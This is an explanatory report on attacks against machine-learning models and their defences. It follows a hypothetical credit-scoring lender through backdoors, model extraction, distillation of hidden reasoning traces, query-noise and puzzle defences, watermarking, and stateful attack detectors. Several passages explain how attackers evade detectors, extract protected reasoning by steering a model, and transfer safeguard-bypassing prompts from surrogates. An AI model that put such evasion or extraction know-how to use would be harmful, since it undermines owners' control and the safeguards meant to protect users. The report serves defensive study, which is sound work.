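The second result should give the lender only limited reassurance, because some combinations of applicant fields are more likely than others, and an insider who plants a rule in the scoring code will choose the trigger rather than draw it at random. However, such an insider is unlikely to know how to obfuscate a circuit. An application that lists an age of 0 and 99 years at one address is about as unusual as an application can be.

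The paper also strengthens the case for monitoring a model in use. It studies detection at run time because earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model alone will reveal. An owner who has the triggering input has information that no test before release could have supplied.

### Giving less away

Many researchers who study extraction would change the model's answers instead of monitoring the queries. The simplest change is to make the answers coarser. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, for example, suggest that owners report confidence as "low", "medium" or "high". Of the attacks listed by Dziedzic and colleagues, the one that needs fewer than 10,000 queries uses only the label the model chooses, so hiding the scores would not stop it. The attack with artificial images does use the full scores. Coarse answers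 therefore mainly hinder attackers who lack realistic data, and a broker has plenty. They also keep an honest broker from distinguishing a client who was nearly refused from one who passed comfortably, if both fall in the same band.

A second possibility is to give some clients false scores. *QUEEN* (2024) is a defence that limits how many queries in a sensitive region of the input space receive true scores, and it relates that limit to the error of the best copy an attacker could train. It can also return scores that push the attacker's copy, or surrogate, in the wrong direction. Training moves the surrogate's prediction towards the score it receives. Suppose that the lender's true score is 0.8 and the surrogate predicts 0.6. QUEEN doubles the surrogate's prediction and subtracts the true score, which gives 0.4. This pulls the prediction down as strongly as the true score would have pulled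 it up. The owner cannot see the surrogate and has to estimate its prediction.

An attacker who suspects that scores have been falsified may try to reconstruct the true ones. QUEEN's analysis gives a lower bound on the remaining error, whatever method the attacker uses. But if a lender used this defence, an honest applicant who received 0.4 instead of 0.8 would probably be refused the loan. The lender could limit false scores to clients it already suspected, but it would need a detector to choose them, and each false positive would give an honest person a wrong credit score. Other defences that send wrong answers to unusual queries also depend on a detector, and Dziedzic and colleagues object that some of them assume the model's owner knows in advance what an attacker's data will look like.

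Some defences distort the probabilities a model returns but keep its top choice. This doesn't affect honest users who need only the decision, but it also doesn't hinder attackers who can learn from decisions alone.

Attackers can also overcome altered decisions with relatively few extra queries. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) models any such defence as a procedure that sometimes returns a random wrong answer. For an undefended linear classifier with d inputs, the number of queries an extractor needs is proportional to d log(1/ε), where ε is now the error allowed in the copy. The paper proves that, with a suitable strategy, random alteration raises this number only by a logarithmic factor. Noise offers weak protection if the owner draws it afresh for every query, because an attacker can repeat a question and take the majority answer. When one answer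 in ten is false, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The owner can respond by storing each false answer and repeating it, but must then keep a record of what clients have asked.

Even honest, exact answers have to run out eventually. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control over their use, proves that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited answers. It derives a cap on the number of answers, N, that an owner can safely give one adversary:

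N < c (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d is the complexity of the model, ε the error of the copy the owner wants to prevent, δ the accepted chance of failure and c a constant. Because ε is squared, an owner who wants to prevent copies with 10 per cent error can give only a quarter as many answers as one who worries only about copies with 5 per cent error. The limit is lower for simple models than for complex ones, so a lender with a short, readable scorecard can give fewer answers. Because c is unspecified, the lender cannot use the formula to decide where to set a limit. An honest broker with many clients may also exceed any limit the lender sets.

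### Puzzles that cost heavy users more

Dziedzic and colleagues leave the model's answers unchanged but make the client's computer solve a puzzle before the client can read each one. The computer must find a string of characters that, added to a challenge from the server, produces a scrambled value beginning with k zeros. It can do this only by trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the expected work. The server can check a solution in one step.

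The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the client has already learned. To estimate this, the owner trains a group of "teacher" models on its data and has them vote on each query. The answer reveals little about the training data when the teachers agree and more when they are divided, and the client's running total grows accordingly. The system predicts what total an ordinary client would have reached after the same number of queries, and sets harder puzzles for clients who have exceeded it.

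In tests with four datasets and eight attacks, attackers' totals grew up to seven times as fast as legitimate users' totals. The puzzles multiplied attackers' computing effort by up to 100 and legitimate users' by less than 2. An attacker who knows of the defence has to look for queries from which they can learn a lot but which appear to reveal little, and these aims conflict.

This is the best-measured of the defences here that keep answers exact, but "up to 100" is the top of the range, and even a hundredfold increase in computing may not deter an attacker. An hour of computing becomes about four days, which a competitor who wants a lender's model could easily manage. The figure for legitimate users is based on the assumption that they send a random selection of ordinary queries. A broker who specialises in unusual clients, such as people who have just moved to the country, may well send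 applications on which the teachers disagree, and would have to do more computing than other honest brokers.

The defence also needs monitoring. The owner has to identify each user and store a running total for each one, though this is a single number rather than a log of queries. A copier with 100 accounts would have 100 small totals and get mostly easy puzzles, unless the owner noticed that the accounts belonged together. The puzzles do make a detector's mistakes less harmful, because a misjudged honest client waits longer for a correct answer instead of losing the account or receiving a false score.

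### Building security in

The last group of critics wants engineers to work through security risks while they design a system. One of them, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group in Virginia, published an architectural risk analysis in 2020 that lists 78 risks across nine components of a typical machine-learning system, from the raw data to the outputs. An owner who only responds to attacks as they come will always be behind, and many of the risks arise well before the endpoint, so monitoring queries and answers would not detect them.

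The lender could prevent some attacks instead of monitoring for them. If it took income figures directly from payroll records, applicants could no longer inflate them by typing a larger number. If two people had to approve every change to the scoring code, a single employee could not plant a backdoor. Neither measure produces false alarms, but the first would create difficulties for honest applicants who are self-employed and have no payroll record.

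Design also has limits. OML shows that an owner could distribute a model in a protected form that resists extraction and forged permissions, provided that indistinguishability obfuscation exists for models of that type. The same technique defeats the defender in the backdoor game. Obfuscation that keeps customers from reading a model would also keep an outside auditor from finding a hidden rule in it, so a lender that bought such a model would have to trust the seller.

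A designer also has to guess what attackers will do. The lender may not have foreseen that brokers would share accounts, or that a supplier's software would contain malicious code. A record of the system in use is one of the few ways to discover a wrong guess. Some design measures need such a record to work. A cap on the number of answers per customer, for example, requires somebody to count the answers and work out which accounts belong to the same customer.

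## What an owner loses when a model is copied or steered

An applicant who overstates their income takes something quite different from the lender than a broker who copies the scoring model does. An owner's control has at least five parts, and an owner can lose one and keep the others:

- Exclusive possession: the owner decides who has the model, or anything that does its job about as well.
- Secrecy: outsiders don't know what the model contains, such as its parameters, training records, hidden instructions or unpublished reasoning.
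- Predictable behaviour: the model gives the outputs its owner intends.
- The power to withdraw or update: the owner can correct the model or switch it off, and the change takes effect everywhere the model runs.
- Attached safeguards: the refusals, filters, checks on customers and human reviews that the owner has put around the model stay with it.

*SoK*, a survey of research on governing machine learning (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), discusses three of these losses. It describes the owner as the party that specifies who can access the trained model and how. It treats a gap between actual and expected outputs as a loss of integrity, and it calls for better ways to patch or retire a model after release. Secrecy needs its own entry because the law protects a trade secret only while its holder makes an effort to keep it secret. Safeguards also need one because a copier can copy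 a model's abilities without its safeguards.

| Attack | Exclusive possession | Secrecy | Predictable behaviour | Withdrawal and updates | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, impersonation | Kept | Mostly kept | Lost for the attacker's own inputs | Kept | Bypassed for those inputs |
| Data poisoning | Kept | Kept | Lost for some or all inputs | Kept, but repair needs clean data | Possibly weakened |
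| Backdoor | Kept | Kept | Lost when the trigger appears | Kept, but useless until someone finds the rule | Bypassed when the trigger appears |
| Model extraction | Partly lost | Partly lost | Kept | Kept for the original only | Missing from the copy unless the copier adds some |
| Theft of the weights | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept for the original only | Removable by the thief |
| Membership inference | Kept | Lost for some training records | Kept | Kept | Kept |
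| Flooding | Kept | Kept | Kept, but answers come late | Kept | Kept |

None of these attacks stops the lender from switching off its own model, but after extraction or theft, the attacker's copy keeps working. The table does not show how much an extractor gets, which depends on the model and has changed greatly in ten years.

### What early extractors recovered

The experiments on BigML and Amazon mentioned earlier come from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). A logistic regression turns the fields of a form, x₁ to x_d, into a probability p by the rule

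ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

An outsider who sends a form and receives p knows everything in this equation except the weights w and the constant b. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen forms are enough to solve for them. If the lender's model had 20 fields and returned exact probabilities, a broker would need 21 applications.

Amazon's service split numerical fields into bands and gave each band its own weight, which gave an attacker more unknowns to solve for. Tramèr and colleagues still extracted a model that predicted income from census data with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, that cost about 15 cents. On BigML they copied a decision tree for German credit data with 1,150 queries in under 11 minutes. They changed one field at a time, and a change in the confidence value meant that the applicant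 had moved to another branch. Both copies had close to perfect fidelity, which is Zhao and colleagues' term for how closely a copy matches its target. The lender would have lost both exclusive possession and secrecy to an attacker who spent less than a few dollars.

Large language models have far too many parameters for this method, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a single layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model ends by multiplying an internal list of h numbers by a large matrix to score each of the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. These lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways, so an outsider who collects enough of them can count those ways to find h, and can then recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues did this for two small OpenAI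 models, Ada (h = 1,024) and Babbage (h = 2,048). They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

Owners lost some secrecy to the attack but almost no exclusive possession of their models, because nobody can run a language model from its last layer alone. OpenAI and Google also changed their APIs to make the attack harder. People who want to copy a language model today mostly train their own model on its output rather than try to recover its parameters.

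### How much a model's reasoning is worth to a copier

Recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually hide this text, called a reasoning trace, and show the user a summary. People who copy models want the full trace because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked its model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic attributes these prompts to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so the grades could serve as rewards in training another model.

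In October 2026 Anthropic published a measurement of how much hidden reasoning text helps a student model (one that learns from another's outputs). *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8 per cent. The benchmark uses automatic tests to check repairs to 500 real faults in software projects, so the students repaired 402 and 359 faults respectively.

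The student with summaries failed on 141 faults and the one with full traces on 98, so hiding the traces produced 44 per cent more failures. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap of 8.6 percentage points, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points. An owner who publishes only summaries therefore keeps something valuable, but a copier can still use them to build a model that programs well. Measuring how much of either student's ability came from Claude would take a third score, for the same student before any training on Claude's work.

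O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises a similar result from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, first with worked examples and then with a little reinforcement learning. Students given exact reasoning traces did better than those given high-level summaries. Both companies sell the models in question and would like to justify hiding the reasoning, so an independent test would be welcome. The direction of the result is still plausible, since a student can learn more from a worked solution than from an outline.

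Hiding a model's reasoning traces doesn't keep them secret if outsiders can get the model to repeat them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who sought protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking any encryption or entering a database. They steered the model in order to copy it, the reverse of the attack described in Section 2. An owner who treats predictable behaviour and secrecy as separate problems could miss this kind of attack, in which a failure of the first led to a failure of the second.

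OpenAI seems to have restored much of this secrecy. O'Shei reports that in the company's own test attacks, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker would now need about 500 attempts for each success, up from about two. These rates apply to the attacks OpenAI tried, and outsiders may think of others.

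In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin prove a general lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. To infer a hidden property with an error of at most ε, an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε) / I queries, where I is the information about that property, in bits, that one reply leaks. This minimum halves if each reply leaks twice as much.

Hiding a model's reasoning hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning and need it because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that some prominent early research on reasoning was built on Google's Gemini while its traces were still visible. Google then hid the traces, and the newsletter thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. The lender has the same choice on a smaller scale, because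 a full explanation of a refused loan helps the applicant but also shows a copier which fields mattered.

### Imitating style and imitating ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known reason to doubt that copying a language model takes much from its owner. The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of output from ChatGPT and similar systems. Human raters at first judged the results competitive with ChatGPT, but tests of specific abilities showed that the imitators had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not heavily cover. The imitators had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy.

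At least in programming, a copy can now have abilities that the imitations of 2023 lacked. An owner could have concluded then that a copier would get something that sounded like the original but was much worse. Now a student model can repair 402 of 500 faults, as judged by automatic tests, which don't measure style. Copiers also now collect reasoning as well as answers. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report that the copiers have taken billions of tokens, at least ten times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used.

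The older result still explains some of what copiers do. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation worked much better on a narrow task with plenty of examples of that task, and that a stronger starting model helped more than additional imitation data. The campaigns Anthropic describes concentrated on a few abilities, mainly programming, software tool use and multi-step reasoning, and the companies behind them had capable models of their own to start from. A copier with a weak model and only a few answers on each of many tasks would probably still get disappointing results.

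The distinction between style and ability hardly matters for the lender. A credit-scoring model has one narrow task, and a broker's applications are examples of exactly that task. A surrogate that gives the same scores can do everything the lender's model can do.

### Using a copy to attack the original

An attacker who has a copy of a model, called a surrogate, can use it to look for inputs that fool the original. How predictably the original then behaves depends partly on the transfer rate, the share of inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the original. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues measured this rate in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They trained surrogates of three classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, using only the labels that the services returned. They then altered images of handwritten digits until the surrogates misread them.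 MetaMind's classifier misread 84 per cent of the altered images, Google's 89 per cent and Amazon's 96 per cent.

These rates are almost certainly too high for a lender to apply to its own model. The attackers could change every pixel of an image, whereas a loan applicant can change only a few fields, some of which the lender can verify. An attack counted as a success if the classifier chose any of the nine wrong digits. The classifiers were also simple by the standards of 2026, and their owners had not trained them to resist such changes.

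But a much lower rate could still be enough for a broker. Suppose only 30 per cent of the applications that fool the surrogate also fool the lender, and the broker sends three of them for different clients. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Each failure leaves a refused application in the lender's records, so a low transfer rate gives the lender more chances to notice the attempts.

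For language models, there is some evidence that copying a model makes attacks developed on the copy more likely to work on the original. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found that prompts developed on freely available models could also make commercial models ignore their safeguards. The prompts worked much more often on OpenAI's models than on some others, and one suggested explanation is that Vicuna, a model used to develop them, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. This was a side observation and not a controlled test. OpenAI and its competitors have also replaced all the models involved.

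### Updates and safeguards after copying

Improving the original model does not change existing copies. The owner has no control over them, but gains an advantage as they become outdated. The broker's surrogate of the lender's model reproduces the scores from the month in which the broker collected them. It becomes less accurate as wages and interest rates change and the lender retrains, so the broker has to copy the model again or accept the errors. Each new round of queries costs money and gives the lender another chance to detect the broker.

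A determined copier can follow a model's updates closely. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a copying campaign it attributes to the Chinese company MiniMax, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A new release may therefore keep its owner ahead only for as long as a competitor needs to collect the model's answers and train on them.

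If the copier publishes the surrogate's weights, anyone can download and run them. Then neither the owner nor the copier can withdraw the model or fix a dangerous fault in every running version.

Developers of large language models worry most that copies will lack the original's safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that replicating a model's core capabilities without its safety measures increases the risk of misuse. Anthropic likewise considers illicit copies "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Later that year, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that distilled models had in practice lacked safeguards in proportion to their abilities. It cited as an example the Chinese developer Zhipu, which Anthropic says distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

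A copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Some safeguards are outside the model, such as a filter that blocks certain questions or a team that closes suspicious accounts, and a copier never receives them. Others are behaviors the model learned in training, such as refusing to help with a weapon. A model trained on the original's answers could learn these from examples of refusals, but someone collecting good solutions to programming problems has little reason to include refusals.

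A copy is not necessarily dangerous. The copier may add safeguards, and a student model that learned only to repair software may have gained no knowledge of weapons. A direct test would compare how often the student refuses dangerous requests, and how well it performs dangerous tasks, before and after distillation. But the owner certainly loses control over which safeguards apply to the copy. A lender loses the same control if a rival copies its scores but not its rule that a person must review every refused application.

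### Whether copying through queries is wrong

All sides accept distillation as a technique. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate", and the NSA, CISA and the FBI recognise it as useful. The complaint is that the accused companies lacked permission. The terms of service did not allow them to use the answers in this way, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

The owner's loss from extraction is commercial. The original model still works, its owner still has it, and the copier paid for the answers, which is why the table shows no loss of predictable behaviour. NSA, CISA and FBI conclude that the copiers develop their models in much less time and for less money. The companies that paid for the original research then have to compete with firms that did not, as a lender might have to compete with a broker who never bought ten years of repayment records.

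Existing law only partly protects the owner. LawAI, a research institute, says that a trade secret requires reasonable efforts to keep it secret, whereas anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs. The owner's best argument is that a distiller with many coordinated accounts learns more than an ordinary customer could. LawAI adds that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full non-public reasoning. The campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 tried to get this reasoning, so hidden reasoning may matter legally as well as technically.

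Critics also accuse the laboratories of a double standard, because they trained their own models on books, articles and websites without the authors' consent. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over pirated books it had downloaded. The judge in that case had ruled that training on the books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The criticism weakens the laboratories' moral complaint, but it doesn't change how much control they lose when a model is copied or steered.

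DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their 2025 paper in *Nature* that their reasoning model R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages containing text generated by other companies' AI. The NSA, CISA and FBI disagree with the denial and list R1 among the models that DeepSeek trained through organised copying campaigns.

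The accusers also disagree about how much the copying matters. The three agencies consider distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". In February, Anthropic claimed only that the companies' progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has long supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and it argues that distillation makes rapid Chinese progress look like evidence that those limits have failed. The extent of copying is therefore also a political issue, and figures from either side deserve some caution.

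### Proving that a model is a copy

An owner who suspects a competitor of copying its model can look for proof in its own records of accounts and payments, which were the basis for Anthropic's accusations, or in the suspected copy itself. Evidence from the copy would help in court. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also point out that unless someone can prove whose model caused harm, nobody can be held responsible for it.

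One way to detect copying is to watermark the model's answers. The owner makes the model choose certain words slightly more often, in a secret pattern that a model trained on the answers may learn. Suppose an unmarked model picks a word from the secret list in half of the cases where it could pick either a listed or an unlisted word. If the suspected copy does so in 5,200 of 10,000 cases, the excess is four standard errors. If the choices are independent, chance would produce an excess this large only about three times in 100,000.

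That calculation rules out chance but not an innocent cause. A competitor may have trained on web pages that contained the owner's marked answers, which DeepSeek's explanation suggests can easily happen, or its writers may favour some of the same words. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) criticises most earlier watermarks of this type because their false-alarm rates are high enough to give a thief "plausible deniability". It proposes having a second language model rewrite the reasoning traces so that they carry a more reliable mark or are less useful for training.

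According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, some copiers systematically check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures. Such checks would probably reveal a mark that made the answers worse. A mark that didn't affect quality would be harder to find, but the copier could still weaken it by paraphrasing the answers before training on them.

Dataset inference can identify a copied model without a mark. Like membership inference, it relies on a classifier's tendency to place the records it was trained on further from the boundary between its possible answers than other records. A surrogate inherits some of this tendency. The owner measures these distances in the suspected copy, both for private training records and for comparable records that the owner's model never saw, and applies a statistical test to the difference. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot reported in *Dataset Inference*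 (2021) that an owner could identify a stolen image classifier with more than 99 per cent confidence while revealing only 50 training records.

*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the test can err in both directions. An independent model could look stolen if its developer had trained it on different records from the same population. A thief could also avoid detection by training the stolen model to give stable answers when its inputs changed slightly, though this made the model somewhat less accurate. The first error would be a serious problem for the lender, because a rival in the same city collects applications from the same kinds of people, and the rival's independent model might look stolen for that reason alone.

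Testing more suspects also produces more false accusations. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of independent models will flag about two of 200 competitors even if none of them has copied anything. A positive result is much stronger evidence against a competitor that the owner already had reason to suspect. The lender could strengthen that evidence further by giving each broker's answers a different mark. If a surrogate carried one broker's mark, the lender could check whether that broker's account had received enough scores to train it.

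## Can an attacker's inputs be told from honest ones?

An owner can test a suspected copy of a model only after the copying is over. The attacker's inputs reach the endpoint much earlier, and the owner can record and check all of them. A lender, for example, can examine each application by itself or compare it with others from the same broker or month.

### Impossible and extreme values

The easiest check is to reject entries that cannot be true. Many databases already refuse impossible combinations of values, and the 2019 O'Reilly essay proposes applying the same data integrity constraints to live applications. A rule that nobody can have lived at an address longer than they have been alive would reject the essay's example of an applicant aged 0 with 99 years at one address. The check targets backdoors, because an insider who plants a hidden rule wants a trigger that no honest applicant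 will set off by accident, such as an impossible combination.

Many possible combinations of values are also rare enough among honest applications to serve as a hidden trigger. If the hidden rule looks for one exact income and one exact loan amount, and honest applicants' figures are spread evenly over 100,000 incomes and 30,000 amounts, an honest application will match about once in three billion. Integrity rules therefore stop only an insider careless enough to choose an impossible combination. They cause honest applicants little trouble, though, because those who break them have mostly mistyped something or left a field blank that the website filled with a zero, and the lender can ask them to correct the form.

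Felipe Almeida, who writes about real-time credit models on digital bank Nubank's engineering blog, suggests a gentler rule. The software replaces any out-of-range value with the nearest valid one, so an age of 0 might become 18. This limits what an applicant can gain from an absurd entry, and it keeps a backdoor from being triggered if it happens before the altered code reads the form. It also destroys the evidence unless the lender keeps the original entries. Almeida recommends monitoring those entries separately anyway, since several processing steps may lie between what the applicant typed and what the model receives.

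He also advises owners to watch the extremes of each field, because changes there can have little effect on the average. In the earlier example, 20 dishonest applicants among 10,000 honest ones raised the average stated income by only 0.1 per cent. If all 20 false incomes were high enough to fall in the top 1 per cent, that group would grow from about 100 applications to 120. The standard deviation of that count is about 10, so the rise would be two standard deviations, which is worth investigating. But a rise of that size also happens by chance in about one month in 40, so a lender that watched both ends of 20 fields would see at least one in most months even without an attacker. Almeida warns of "alert fatigue" for this reason and would rather set alarms on the lender's decisions than on individual fields.

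### Unusual combinations

An application can be odd even if every entry in it is ordinary. Few honest applicants are 19 and have an income of $200,000, for example, though neither is unusual by itself. Owners look for such cases with anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal from honest inputs and score each new input by how far it departs from that. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) compared two such detectors on evasion attacks.

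An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to encode an application as a set of numbers and rebuild the application from them. Because it learned from honest applications, it relies on their regularities, such as the link between income and existing debt. If an application breaks those regularities, the rebuilt version differs from the original, and the size of the difference is the anomaly score. Itzhakev and colleagues flagged an input if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average for honest inputs.

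An isolation forest picks a field and a cut-off at random, splits the applications into those above and those below, and repeats this within each group until every application is alone. A 19-year-old with an income of $200,000 is isolated after a few splits, whereas a typical applicant takes many more. The forest averages the number of splits over many random trees, 100 in this experiment, and flags the applications with low averages.

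Itzhakev and colleagues trained a separate detector for each answer the model could give. An applicant who should have been refused but gets approved by altering a few figures may look ordinary among applicants in general, yet odd among the approved ones.

Detection rates varied widely. On a dataset of Twitter users whom annotators had labelled as hateful or not, the isolation forest flagged 100 per cent of the altered inputs from one attack, while the autoencoder flagged only 50 per cent. The autoencoder flagged none of the altered inputs that the model had placed in one of the two classes. For another attack, both detectors flagged about half of the altered inputs on two of the four models tested. False-positive rates were below 5 per cent throughout.

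Even the 100 per cent result is weak evidence of how well a detector would work on loan applications. That attack changed about 103 fields of each record, while attacks that the researchers had prepared on a surrogate model changed about seven. An applicant who inflates only their income changes much less, so a detector has less to find. The people the detector flags by mistake are honest applicants with unusual lives, such as a pensioner with a large income or somebody who has just arrived in the country. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the lender would flag 500 of its 10,000 honest applicants a month, and they would be the same kinds of people each time.

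Hall would also use autoencoders against extraction. Somebody who wants to copy a model but has no realistic data may fill in the fields at random, and the lender could refuse to score such forms. This check should rarely flag honest applications, since hardly any look random apart from the dummy forms that a broker's programmers send to test a connection. It will not stop a broker who copies the model using real clients' details.

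### Repeated records

Detecting membership inference requires a different comparison, because the attacker has to send the record being tested or something very close to it. Hall therefore suggests that owners log and investigate any input nearly identical to a record used to develop the model.

The honest people this check flags are returning customers. Somebody who borrowed three years ago may be in the training data and now apply for another loan with the same address and job. The lender can clear many of them by age, because a real customer is now three years older than in the old record, whereas an attacker needs to send the record unchanged. The check also requires the lender to keep its training data accessible to the live system, where a thief might find it.

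Hall proposes countering impersonation by counting how many similar applications have arrived recently. The lender could send any application that resembles earlier ones to a member of staff. Later, it could include the count when it retrains the model, so that the model learns to give poor scores to applications with many lookalikes.

*Resilient Identity Crime Detection* (Phua, Smith-Miles and colleagues, 2012) studied near-duplicates in several million real credit applications. In one example, two credit-card applications share an address, telephone number and date of birth, but one is in the name of John Smith and the other in the name of Joan Smith. A fraudster may have sent both, but John and Joan may also be twins who live together, or one person may have applied twice and mistyped a letter.

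The system uses two scores to separate these cases. One lowers the suspicion if two applications have a link that is common among honest people, such as coming from spouses or housemates. The system learns which links are common by counting them, and keeps recounting because families and households change. It also varies its own settings so that fraudsters cannot easily pass off invented relatives as real ones. The other score raises the suspicion if the number of applications that share a value, such as a telephone number, suddenly jumps.

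Phua and colleagues have good reason to expect such jumps. A thief can use a stolen identity only until the victim finds out, so he has to work fast. Someone who invents identities will want to reuse one that has already succeeded. Fraudsters would have to give up much of their income to avoid duplicates. The data supported the idea that successful frauds arrive in sharp spikes.

An advertising campaign can also change the pattern of honest applications, so the lender has to know what its marketing department is doing. This research also shows a danger in Hall's idea of retraining the model on the count. An employee who checks the Smiths' applications can find out that they are twins, but a model that has learned to penalize lookalikes would give both of them a worse score.

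### Searching around one input

An attacker who searches for an adversarial example by trial and error sends near-duplicate queries, each repeating the last with a small change chosen using the model's earlier answers. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting this search rather than the finished example. They call the method stateful because the detector keeps a history of queries.

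Chen and colleagues' detector stores each account's recent queries. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar stored ones, averages their distances from the new query, and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. The experiments used small photographs. Shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixel values, so Chen and colleagues trained a network, the similarity encoder, to turn pictures that look alike to a person into similar lists of numbers, and measured distances between those lists. They set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of the training pictures would raise an alarm if somebody sent them all in random order.

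Two published attacks still succeeded every time. One needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, and the other needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both set off one alarm for every 51 queries. The detector cannot raise an alarm until it has 50 earlier queries to compare, and it clears the history after each alarm, so it flagged these attacks about as often as its design allows. If the owner closed the account at every alarm, the first attack would use up 288 accounts to produce one adversarial example.

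A lender would have to adjust this method, because a person who applies for a loan ten times with ten different incomes is already suspicious, but the detector would need another 41 applications. Comparing each application with two or three earlier ones would be faster. But Chen and colleagues found that with fewer neighbours they had to set a lower threshold to keep false positives at 0.1 per cent, which lets an attacker make smaller changes between applications without being flagged. The method also cannot catch an attacker who searches on a surrogate model and sends the lender only the result.

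The 0.1 per cent figure is probably too optimistic for real clients, whose queries are seldom in random order. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) names unexpected similarity between honest queries as a main weakness of detectors that compare queries one by one. A security camera, for instance, sends thousands of nearly identical pictures of the same corridor. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to avoid flagging such clients by also testing whether the model's successive scores depend on one another. An attacker's scores do, because the attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, but Lee and colleagues expect the scores of ordinary camera frames to vary independently. With this test, their detector had a false-positive rate of at most 6 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for a leading detector that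 used similarity alone.

In lending, the sequence of a person's applications may not reveal whether they are an attacker. An honest applicant who is refused a $20,000 loan may well ask for $15,000 and then $12,000. These applications are nearly identical, and each depends on the answer to the one before. The applicant is searching for the model's cut-off just as an attacker would, except that the applicant's figures are true. The lender can confirm that by checking payslips, but not by studying the sequence.

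Adaptive attackers have already got past several stateful detectors, as *AdvQDet* (2024) and Lee and colleagues both report.

### Why fewer false alarms mean fewer detections

The owner of a stateful detector has to decide how similar is too similar. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove upper limits on what any choice can achieve. Their simplest case translates easily to a single field. Suppose that the lender rounds each stated income to the nearest $10,000 and flags an application if its rounded income matches an earlier one. Suppose also, in the lender's favour, that honest incomes are so far apart that they rarely collide. An attacker starts from one income and adds random amounts with a standard deviation of β, measured in units of $10,000. If f is the false-positive rate, then

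detection rate ≤ 1 − 2 (1 − Φ(1 / 2β)) (1 − f)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that lies below z.

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 98.8 per cent if the attacker varies the income by about $2,000 (β = 0.2), and 38.9 per cent if the attacker varies it by about $10,000. In the second case, accepting ten times as many false positives would raise the limit only to 44.5 per cent, so in this example the limit depends far more on how much the attacker varies the income than on the false-positive rate the lender accepts.

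A more general theorem replaces the rounding with any encoder that roughly preserves distances. The limit then also depends on how far apart honest queries usually are. If they lie close together, as they would for a lender whose applicants all live in one city and earn similar wages, the owner has to set a small distance threshold to avoid flagging them, and an attacker can then escape detection with smaller changes.

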